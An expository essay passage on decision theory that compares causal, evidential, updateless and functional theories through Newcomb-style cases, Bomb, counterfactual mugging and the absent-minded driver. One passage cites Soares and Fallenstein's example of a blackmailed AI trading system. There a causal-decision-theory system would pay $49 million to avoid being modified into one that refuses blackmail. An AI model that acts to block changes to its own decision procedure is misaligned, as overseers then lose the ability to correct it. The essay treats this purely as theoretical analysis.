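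A hitchhiker who accepts this reasoning thinks that paying is rational, so she does not have to act against her own judgement, as she would if she thought that paying was irrational but good for her character. Meacham says that his rule demands no more of agents than standard decision theory does.

Doing without plans has a drawback, however. Eve has no best strategy, because taking one more piece always improves a finite total. Meacham's rule therefore permits any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit. Eve may stop after 100 pieces, but once she has taken 100, she may instead follow a strategy of stopping after 200. The rule never requires her to bring about her own expulsion, but it doesn't forbid it, whereas a resolute Eve with a plan must stop.

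The rule also evaluates strategies as if the agent were certain to carry them out. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive decision theory she should go. That is bad advice, and Meacham lists it among the theory's counterintuitive results.

Many people find paying the mugger just as counterintuitive. One reader of Nesov's post tried to make it seem more natural with an example. A company is selling the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100 each, and one of them must win. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Another reader pointed out that you also have a long relationship with your neighbour to protect, while the mugger's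 victim has no such relationship with the mugger. The comparison therefore supports paying the mugger only if the relationship isn't our reason for repaying the neighbour.

In a symmetric version of the case, one can no longer object that the reward is merely hypothetical. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if he predicted that the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who never pays gains nothing. But this is weaker support for ignoring the result of the toss than it seems, because EDT also recommends paying if the agent expects to make the same choice however the coin lands. Her paying is then evidence that the reward is coming.

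Other readers imagined a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the mugger. If the agent's prior assigns probability p to meeting the rival and 1 − p to meeting the mugger, the paying policy is worth 4,950(1 − p) and the refusing policy 10,000p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. The agent cannot ignore the rival because she is now facing the mugger, since that would be updating, which she is not supposed to do. To defend paying, she has to argue that rivals were unlikely from the start, so the advice depends on which prior she should use.

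### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong a year before Meacham's paper appeared. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to two ideas. The first is to choose a policy before taking account of one's observations. The second is to treat the choice as determining the output of an algorithm, and therefore the output of every physical system that runs it.

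To explain why both ideas are needed, they describe a wealthy AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the system from its source code has written a virus that will cost the system and himself $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. An updateless version of CDT recommends a policy of refusing, because this policy causes the researcher to expect a refusal and not release the virus.

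Now suppose the researcher bases his prediction on a copy of the system's original code, which he took before the system could change itself. Nothing the system does now can affect that copy, so updateless CDT recommends paying. UDT recommends refusing, because the system and the copy run the same algorithm, and if that algorithm outputs "refuse", it does so in both places.

Yudkowsky and Soares build FDT on the same idea. They say two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to the same sum, even if neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function the way the calculators' answers depend on arithmetic, so FDT recommends taking one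 box. Whether an agent has the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats does not depend on that function, so FDT also recommends petting the kitten.

FDT also handles observations differently from CDT. When a follower of CDT sees that the large box is full, she revises her probabilities. A follower of FDT instead asks what would follow from each output her decision function could give for the input "the large box is full". The predictor's decision whether to fill the box depends on that output, so she leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in their preferred version the agent compares whole policies, which makes it very close to UDT. According to Demski, FDT was meant as an umbrella term for this family of theories, and UDT illustrates the central points more concretely.

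Meacham's agent needs a prior and a way of comparing strategies. A follower of UDT or FDT also needs to know how the world would differ if an algorithm had a different output. Both pairs of researchers acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general account of this, which is the basis for the complaint that FDT has no definite content.

### Dependence and updating

Wei Dai's two ideas answer the two questions that the commitment proposal separated: what depends on a choice, and whether to update. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, work out all the combinations. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A mechanised graph adds a node for whatever produces each variable, and in the case of the agent's decision D this is her decision rule, R. A predictor's forecast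 depends on R. Writing U for utility and x for what the agent has observed, they define four formulas:

Updateful: E[U | D, x] or E[U | do(D), x]

Updateless: E[U | R] or E[U | do(R)]

Evidential theories use the formulas without "do". In the other formulas, "do" means setting the variable from outside and changing only what lies downstream of it. Causal theories apply these formulas to a graph of physical causes, while functional theories apply them to a graph whose arrows also represent logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues compare the resulting six theories on three problems.

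| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, updateful theories recommend taking both boxes and updateless theories recommend taking one, regardless of what they treat as depending on the choice. Counterfactual mugging divides them in the same way, because an agent who takes the result of the toss as given has nothing to gain by paying. The twins observe nothing before they choose, so updating makes no difference in their case, and the theories differ only over whether one twin's choice depends on the other's.

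Rejecting CDT because it recommends defecting against a perfect copy therefore does not by itself give someone a reason to pay the mugger. A causal theorist can also pay him, if she thinks of herself as choosing a rule that affects his prediction. The ordinary Newcomb problem is a poor guide to either question, because changing CDT's answer to either one is enough to make it recommend one-boxing.

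MacDermott and colleagues find that agents act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to acting only if they both evaluate rules and stop conditioning on what they have observed. Evaluating rules is not enough, because an agent who compares them after seeing the full box still takes the extra $1,000.

They also compare what an agent would need to find out to use each theory. For EDT, she could observe how similar agents fared. For CDT, she could run an experiment that assigns acts to agents at random, and for updateless CDT, one that assigns decision rules at random. FDT requires knowing what would follow from changing an algorithm's output everywhere at once, and they know of no experiment, even in principle, that would show this. They therefore suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt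 are well defined, such as those in which a disease causes both a habit and an illness.

### Theories that recommend other theories

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, so one can apply each theory to that choice. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending, relative to given probabilities and utilities, if the strategy its followers would carry out is among those the rule ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, acquire new aims or break the rule, since any good rule might fail this test for them.

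Even with these restrictions, both standard theories sometimes fail. In transparent Newcomb, EDT ranks the strategy of leaving the $1,000 above the strategy of taking it, but EDT's followers take it. In Eve's case, CDT ranks the strategy of stopping after 100 pieces far above the strategy of taking every piece, but a CDT follower takes every piece.

Soares and Fallenstein ask what kind of agent CDT recommends becoming. Suppose someone is about to copy an agent, who will then face her copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent turn herself into a cooperator, because this causes both her and her copy to cooperate and raises her payoff from 1 to 2. After the copying, CDT recommends against the same change, even though her aims are the same, because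 changing herself would no longer change the copy.

The theory that CDT recommends adopting is therefore a hybrid that follows the best policy in problems that begin after the agent adopts it, but still treats earlier predictions and copies as beyond her influence. In the case where the researcher has the AI system's original code, Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT system might pay $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse blackmail, because it would be certain that the researcher was going to release the virus anyway, and 49 + 100 is less than 150.

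Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a theory whose own standards require its followers to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way. They can appeal to Parfit's argument that a theory may be right about acts even if people would do better not to follow it. But in Parfit's robber case, the father needs to be irrational, because the robber's threats fail only if the father can't respond to them sensibly. The predictor in transparent Newcomb cares only about which boxes the agent would take, and she can satisfy him by leaving the $1,000 for what she considers good reasons. Anyone who says that he rewards irrationality is therefore already assuming that leaving the $1,000 is irrational.

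However, self-recommendation can't establish the policy view on its own. Any rule that ranks strategies by a fixed standard and then follows the top one passes this test, even if the standard is alphabetical order. Whether EDT passes also depends on when one applies the test. A strategy of paying is better than what EDT recommends according to the probabilities that the mugger's victim has before the toss, but a strategy of refusing is $100 better according to those she has after the coin lands tails. EDT's failure before the toss counts against it only if her earlier probabilities still have some bearing on what she should do after it, which an updateful theorist denies.

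### Bomb

MacAskill's Bomb case, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is a hard test of the view that the best policy settles what one should do. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she left that box empty. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

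CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left, even though you know you will burn to death. If your decision function had output "Left", the predictor's simulation would also have chosen Left, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars, and that the prediction concerns what you would do on seeing the bomb. If your policy is to take Left even then, you almost always find the box empty and pay nothing, but you die once in 10²⁴ cases, so your expected loss is D/10²⁴ dollars. If your policy is to take Right on seeing the bomb, you almost always see it and lose $100. The Left policy therefore has the smaller expected loss if D is less than about 10²⁶. If D is 10 million, for example, the Left policy's expected loss is $10⁻¹⁷. If D is more than 10²⁶, you would have to refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of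 death even in return for $10¹⁷.

So the Left policy is better by any ordinary valuation of one's life, yet almost nobody would take the box with the bomb in it. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation to take it is much less plausible than even the least plausible recommendations of EDT or CDT. He blames FDT's violation of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain which state you are in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. He argues that no theory of expected utility is needed to see this, because under certainty there is no expectation to take. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

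The principle also applies to cases other than Bomb. The hitchhiker in the city knows what paying will cost her and that it will bring her nothing. Anyone who accepts an unrestricted version of Guaranteed Payoffs must say that she should keep the money, and that the agent who sees the full box should take both boxes. Those who think she should pay the driver have already rejected that version of the principle, so they need another reason to resist the best policy's recommendation in Bomb. The calculation that favors the policy already includes the size of the loss, which would be the obvious reason to give.

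### Why use old probabilities?

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski replies that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. He calls this account the problem's construction and proposes to judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. If the predictor were perfect, nobody who would take Left could ever see the bomb, so Bomb is possible only because the predictor has a tiny error rate. But that error rate also makes the odds a trillion trillion to one that the Left policy does better, so Demski compares someone who objects to Left to a gambler complaining after losing a bet with those odds in his favor.

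The comparison is flawed because the gambler has already lost his money, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still take the other box. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could walk away without paying. Demski could agree but reply that a bookmaker won't offer the bet to anyone he can foresee walking away. That is a good reason to want to be someone who pays up, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason to pay up after losing.

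Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Demski's kind of demand. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, this person should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. In his view, how a choice arose is generally irrelevant to which option is right. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

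MacAskill also objects to evaluating choices by the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argues that avocado would still be the better choice by your prior, which is absurd. Demski answers that this confuses a policy with a single act. Even by the prior, the policy of choosing whichever filling you turn out to like is better than always choosing avocado, so an updateless agent eats the hummus. She uses what she has learned to decide which part of the policy applies, and she acts differently from an updating agent only if what she would do in one situation affects her prospects in another.

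Meacham makes the same point about his own theory. He then answers the remaining objection, raised by several people, who asked why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. He replies that this depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities, the question assumes that standard decision theory is correct. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current probabilities. And if the question is why one should believe cohesive decision theory, he answers that it gives the intuitively correct verdicts.

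This reply successfully rebuts the charge of incoherence by showing that the question, as it stands, assumes an answer, and that an updateless agent need not be ignoring her evidence. It is much weaker as a positive reason for using the old probabilities. Guaranteed Payoffs raises the same worry without assuming standard decision theory, because it applies only under certainty and doesn't mention expected utility. An updateless theorist will say that this principle begs the question too, but it has considerable appeal to people who hold no decision theory. Meacham's last answer also makes the argument for his theory depend entirely on its verdicts in particular cases. The theory handles the hitchhiker and Eve well but Bomb badly.

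### What the simulation sees

In Bomb, the predictor runs a simulation of the agent. Wei Dai noticed that MacAskill's description leaves out whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in the left box, and the best policy depends on whether it does. In the table, D is again the dollar value of avoiding death, and the entries are expected losses.

| Policy | The simulation sees a bomb | The simulation sees an empty box |
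|---|---|---|
| take Left whatever you see | D/10²⁴ | D/10²⁴ |
| take Right if you see a bomb, otherwise Left | about $100 | $100/10²⁴ |

If the simulation sees an empty box, it takes Left on either policy, so the real agent almost never finds a bomb. If the agent finds one, the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and taking Right loses the agent nothing in any other case. UDT then recommends Right, which matches intuition.

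If the simulation sees a bomb, UDT recommends Left, but the agent now has reason to wonder whether she is the simulation. Suppose that she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, taking Left means burning to death. She should therefore take Right. Wei Dai points out that UDT can't give this answer, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". UDT makes the simulated agent care about what happens to the real one. People plausibly do have such selfish values, and Wei Dai suggests that these may partly explain MacAskill's intuition. This explanation does not apply if the predictor can work out the agent's choice without creating anything that might wonder who it is.

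Another commenter objected that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to take Left if she could do so before opening her eyes. Wei Dai agreed, but imagined her replying that she never bound herself and that, given what she cares about, it is now rational to take Right. Wei Dai was not sure how to answer her without showing that something is wrong with caring about oneself in that way.

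## The view that standard theory gives the intuitive answer once the case is described correctly

Wei Dai's two points about Bomb both concern how the case is described. One is about the agent's beliefs, since she might be the simulation, and the other is about her utilities, since a simulated agent may or may not care what happens to the real one. Another view of the clash also focuses on the description. If an expected utility formula gives an absurd answer, the formula may be right but the agent's probabilities, her utilities or the list of things she can do may have been wrongly specified.

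This view is appealing because, if it is right, nobody would have to burn to death because a policy looked best under their prior, and the hitchhiker would not be irrational to pay. But anyone who can choose the inputs freely can get any answer. The view therefore needs cases with an independent reason to accept the new inputs, and its best case does not involve a predictor.

### The absent-minded driver

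In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver going home from a bar. To get home, which is worth 4 to her, she must leave the motorway at the second junction. The first junction leads into a disastrous area, worth 0, and if she passes both she has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another. She knows this before she leaves the bar.

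Her policy has to treat the two junctions alike. She gets 0 if she always exits and 1 if she always continues, so no definite plan takes her home, but a random one sometimes does. If she continues with probability p at every junction, her policy is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

On this policy she meets the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three in five of the junctions she meets are first ones. When she reaches a junction, it therefore seems reasonable for her to give probability 0.6 to being at the first. Suppose she reconsiders her whole policy with that belief. If she is at the first junction, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If she is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The average, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, is highest at p = 1/3, so she switches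 to that policy, which she now values at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for her original 2/3. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 gets only 1 per trip on average, the same as if she had headed for the motel from the start.

Nothing happened on the road to justify the change. She knew in the bar that she would reach a junction, and she still wants the same things. The new policy isn't stable either. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 is at the first junction three times in four, and if she believes this, continuing with probability 1/2 looks best. Updating her belief to match that policy makes 5/12 look best, and repeating the process brings her to 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

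She mistakenly counts the second junction twice. When she supposes she is at the first junction, she lets her new policy also settle what she does at the second, and she counts the second junction again when she supposes she is already there. Suppose she instead treats only her present act as up to her, and assumes she continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. She is indifferent, so she has no reason to abandon her plan.

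This is how CDT evaluates acts, because it ignores what her act now tells her about her act at the other junction. For any p, the gain from continuing instead of exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of V(p), and the denominator is the average number of junctions she meets per trip. So when she judges a single act at a junction, she is in effect checking whether a slightly different policy would have been better in the bar, and at the best policy none would have been. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in every problem of this kind, an agent following a policy that is best in advance has no reason to depart from it when she judges one act at a time with beliefs formed in this way.

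### Doubts about the driver

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that the example contains no paradox. The considerations in the bar and at the junction differ, but they support the same choice. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) similarly concludes that the driver values her plan differently once she is on the road, but that this gives her no reason to drop it.

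In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein sort the responses to their article and find that most recover the original plan, but by incompatible arguments. They doubt that judging only the present act is the one correct approach. They ask, as an evidential theorist would, why a driver who changes her mind now should treat this as a one-off that tells her nothing about what she will do in identical circumstances later.

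The choice of beliefs matters as well. The driver could start from the probabilities of whole trips and divide each trip's probability equally among the junctions on it. One trip in three ends at the first junction and two in three pass through both, so she would give 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 to being at the first. Continuing then has an expected utility of 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so she abandons her plan if she follows CDT. An evidential theorist does better with these beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein report a finding by Grove and Halpern which implies that every policy has the same expected utility at the junction as in the bar, if one recalculates the beliefs for each policy. So each theory can recover the best policy, but only with its own way of forming beliefs, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to settle the beliefs before applying a decision theory.

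The driver also needs a way to randomise, such as a coin. If she can only plan to exit or to continue, the best plan is to continue. She then thinks she is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. But if she is someone who exits, she must be at the first junction, where exiting is a disaster, so she should continue after all. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, and they see no reason why rationality should require a randomising device.

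Even so, an ordinary maximiser can sometimes act as though she had bound herself. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) studies a negotiation in which one side repeatedly proposes one of two plans and the other accepts or refuses. If they don't agree by a deadline, both get nothing. A respondent who keeps track of time will accept the worse plan in the last period, because it beats nothing, and the proposer can exploit this from the beginning. A respondent who can't tell which period it is may refuse, since a better offer could still come. In one equilibrium, the proposer foresees the refusal and offers the respondent's favourite plan straight away. Wittbrodt shows that such a respondent behaves like someone who committed in advance to a single policy for the whole negotiation. In another equilibrium, however, the respondent always gives in, so losing track of time doesn't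 guarantee a good outcome.

### Being the simulation

An agent whom a predictor simulates is in much the same position as the driver, because she faces the same choice twice and can't tell which occasion this is. Beliefs about who, where or when one is, such as the driver's credence of 0.6, are called self-locating beliefs. Cooper and colleagues ask whether they can lead a follower of CDT to the best policy in Newcomblike problems generally.

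Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it, which is worth $1,000,000. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected value of one-boxing is therefore higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. It remains higher as long as her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

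She can accept this without supposing that she influences the past. According to the simulation argument, the agent controls either the prediction or the real choice but doesn't know which, whereas a follower of FDT chooses as though she controlled both.

The argument also applies when the boxes are open, provided the predictor finds out what she would do by simulating her in front of a full large box. She then can't be sure that the million she sees is really there, because she may be the simulation. If she is, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to fill the large box. The earlier case for taking both boxes assumed that she could be sure the million was there.

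Cooper and colleagues treat a predictor who is right three times out of four as someone who tosses a coin. On heads he decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The agent might be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails. If she weights these by how often she expects each to occur, as the driver did with junctions, each gets 1/3. This way of assigning probabilities is called thirding, after the answer it gives in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss. The expected value of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. She expects to face the choice 1.5 times, and multiplying by 1.5 gives $499,000, which is exactly the difference between the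 two policies' ex ante values.

If she splits each coin outcome's probability among the occasions it contains, she assigns a probability of only 1/4 to being the simulation. She still takes one box here. But if the predictor's accuracy were between about 50.05% and 50.1%, she would take both boxes, even though one-boxing would be the better policy.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the simulated agent wants the real one to get the money, even though the simulated agent won't be around to spend it. Wei Dai questioned this assumption in Bomb. The second is that the prediction is something the agent could be. This is plausible enough when the predictor runs a detailed simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest extending it to any prediction that matches the agent's behaviour, because whether one identifies with something might depend only on what it does.

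An example used to defend this view also shows a difficulty with it. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin can see her own shoes, so by ordinary standards she knows which twin she is, and causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to defect. For CDT to recommend cooperating, she must give some probability to being in a position that her evidence seems to rule out. She would have good reason to do so if there were a simulation in which a twin saw the wrong shoes. Without such a simulation, the belief seems to have no support except that it leads to the right choice.

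### What the theorems cover

If the agent cooperates with probability p, a twin might cooperate with probability F(p), and the shape of F determines which beliefs work. Cooper and colleagues say that CDT permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it would not gain, by the causal formula, from departing from it in a single choice.

| How others' behaviour depends on hers | What she can believe | Result |
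|---|---|---|
| a polynomial that needs no negative coefficients | others run a fixed number of simulations of her | CDT permits every best policy |
| any continuous function | others run many simulations, which approximate the true dependence | as the simulations increase, some policies that CDT permits approach the best ones |
| any differentiable function | others run simulations that match the dependence close to her actual policy | CDT permits every best policy |

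Polynomials arise because, when someone samples the agent's act a fixed number of times and responds to the results, the probability of each response is a polynomial in p. A square root, for example, can't arise this way. Cooper and colleagues also give a version without simulations for differentiable functions, in which the agent weights each place she might be by how strongly behaviour there responds to small changes in her policy.

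Their theorems show that CDT permits the best policy, though it may permit others too. In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora's captors wake her twice and in between give her a drug that stops her forming memories. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Each time she wakes, she behaves as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and then, with probability 5/6, done what most of them did. Dorothea therefore assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

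| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | Does CDT permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst. CDT permits both because its verdict depends only on the slope of the ex ante value, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. If Dorothea adjusted her policy in small steps, she would move away from 0.36, but she might end up never cooperating. She could instead compare the permitted policies by their ex ante value and choose the best, but then she would be using the policy standard to decide, and the causal formula would only confirm her choice. Newcomb's problem is simpler because one-boxing is the only policy CDT permits if the predictor always simulates her and she uses thirding.

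In other cases, redescription does not make standard theory give the intuitive answer. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if he expects the agent to drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent who expects to follow it knows that the wine is safe, and concludes that she might as well have some. She may give some probability to being the predictor's model of her, in which case her drinking would lead him to poison the wine. This gives her no reason to abstain, because if the real agent never drinks, it makes no difference to her whether the wine contains poison.

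Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions can justify the best policy here. First, the agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and must think that her act determines what that copy does. Second, she must give no probability to being in a situation that cannot arise.

The trouble comes from the jump between zero and the smallest positive probability of drinking. If the predictor ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if it drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and CDT would permit that. The original case may still be possible, because a predictor who reads the agent's intentions might detect a one-in-a-trillion chance of drinking, though one who watches only what simulations do could not. The theorems also assume that copies with the same policy randomise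 independently, and Cooper and colleagues show that they need this assumption too.

Finding the best policy that CDT permits is much harder than finding one that it approximately permits. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a huge range of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. On 61 test problems, a commercial program that searches for the best policy finished about 28% of them, while methods that look only for a permitted policy finished between 72% and 98%.

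In the examples Tewolde and colleagues report where the commercial program finished, the quicker methods had found equally good policies. But they also construct a problem in which all their quick methods stop at a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best. CDT always permits the best policy in these problems, so finding the best permitted policy is the same hard problem as finding the best policy overall. An agent with limited computing power could therefore follow CDT faultlessly and still do badly.

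### Changing what the agent wants

Simulations do not help much with Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver may be good at reading faces. Standard theory can also give the intuitive answer if the agent's utilities are different. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers whether evolution should have favoured agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins. He answers that evolution could have produced such agents by making them care about different things, without giving them a new decision theory.

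In his version of the twins' problem, Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish Twinky who follows CDT confesses, as in the earlier versions. Suppose instead that she minds the clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. So she should stay silent, and she will if she follows CDT.

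Schwarz treats blackmail similarly. Someone proud enough would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. The same idea applies to promises. If breaking her word is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $5,000, then under CDT she should hand over the $1,000 in the city, so she can honestly promise in the desert to pay.

This is a fairly convincing account of why people have the intuitions they do. Schwarz's considerate CDT agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether they are open or closed, because kindness and pride have no bearing on that choice. This fits the many people who would pay the driver but take both open boxes, and it agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that moral overtones explain the difference.

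One can test whether an intuition about the hitchhiker is about honesty by imagining a driver who can't detect lies and rescues anyone who says she will pay. His decision to rescue the hitchhiker doesn't depend on whether she would pay once in the city, so if she wants only money and survival, her best policy is to promise and then keep the $1,000. Someone who thinks she should still pay is probably thinking about honesty, which makes their judgement about the original case weaker evidence that the best policy determines the right act.

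Values are an imprecise substitute for a policy, though. A man who refuses blackmail out of pride will also refuse a blackmailer who threatens everybody without trying to predict them. His refusal deters nobody and ruins him, while an updateless agent would pay if that was her best policy against such a person. Values can also be outweighed when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the driver charges $100,000 and the hitchhiker still values keeping her word at $5,000. CDT tells her to keep the money once she is in the city. Her best policy is still to pay, which has an expected cost of $109,000, compared with roughly $990,000 for refusing. CDT and her best policy conflict again, and she can't remove the conflict by deciding to care more about promises than she does.

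### Caring about one's own world

In counterfactual mugging, changing the utilities supports the opposite choice. The coin has landed tails and the agent is asked to pay $100. Had it landed heads, she would have received $10,000 if her policy was to pay on tails. Wei Dai suggests that people find both paying and taking the bomb bizarre because they have indexical values, which depend on who and where they are, and UDT leaves such values out. A person who cares only about what happens in the actual world gets nothing she wants from a prize in another.

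Suppose a dollar if the coin lands heads matters w times as much to her as a dollar if it lands tails. By her prior, paying is worthwhile if ½ × w × $10,000 is more than ½ × $100, which means w is above 1%. So someone who refuses cares less than a hundredth as much about how things would have gone on heads as about how they go on tails.

This makes her more like Ulysses than like the hitchhiker. Before the toss, "my own world" could turn out to be the heads world or the tails world, and she wants to do well in both. After the toss, it means only the tails world. She would bind herself beforehand to pay, but afterwards she would rather not, and she has not miscalculated at either time.

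It is unclear how much this differs from ordinary updating, because only the product of an outcome's probability and its utility affects the choice. An agent who gives heads a probability of one half but doesn't care what happens if the coin lands heads will refuse the mugger, and so will an agent who cares about heads but gives it probability zero. We can't tell these agents apart by their behaviour. Someone who thinks a rational agent ought to update will say that Wei Dai has redescribed updating in terms of values.

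Changing the agent's beliefs and changing her values can also have opposite effects on what CDT recommends. Suppose the predictor works out what the agent would do on tails by simulating her being told that the coin landed tails. When she hears this, she should assign probability 0.5 to being the simulation, in which case the coin really landed heads. If she cares about the real person's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 to her, so CDT recommends paying. If she cares only about herself, she gains nothing by paying as a simulation and loses $100 by paying as a real person, so she should refuse. A defender of standard theory can reach either answer, and must say which description is true of the agent before claiming that the theory gives the intuitive one.

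### Correcting the description or changing the case

A new description of a case is a correction if one has reason to accept it before knowing what the theory would then recommend. The driver's 0.6 meets this standard because it is how often she would be right if she made the trip many times. The belief that one may be a simulation also meets it if one knows that the predictor runs simulations, but the belief that one may be a twin with different shoes does not.

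Utilities are harder to judge, because whoever writes a thought experiment can stipulate what the agent wants. Most real hitchhikers would care about cheating a rescuer. If the case stipulates that this one doesn't, then assuming she does changes the case. That assumption may still be a good explanation of why readers want her to pay, since they can easily read their own values into the story despite the stipulation. If so, there is reason to doubt the intuition, but the theory isn't vindicated, because it still recommends keeping the money in the case as stipulated.

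At the extreme, one could give the agent an overriding desire to do whatever her best policy prescribes. CDT would then recommend paying the driver, leaving the $1,000 and handing $100 to the mugger, as an updateless theory does. But this desire explains nothing, since one has to work out the best policy before one knows which acts would satisfy it. The conflict also remains for a hitchhiker who wants only her life and her money, because she has no such desire.

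## Where policy-based theories also miss the intuitive policy

Someone who wants above all to follow her best policy still has to find out what it is. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are supposed to be ways of finding it, but in some problems they give an answer that their own supporters consider wrong, and in others it is hard to say what the right answer is.

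### The numbered copies

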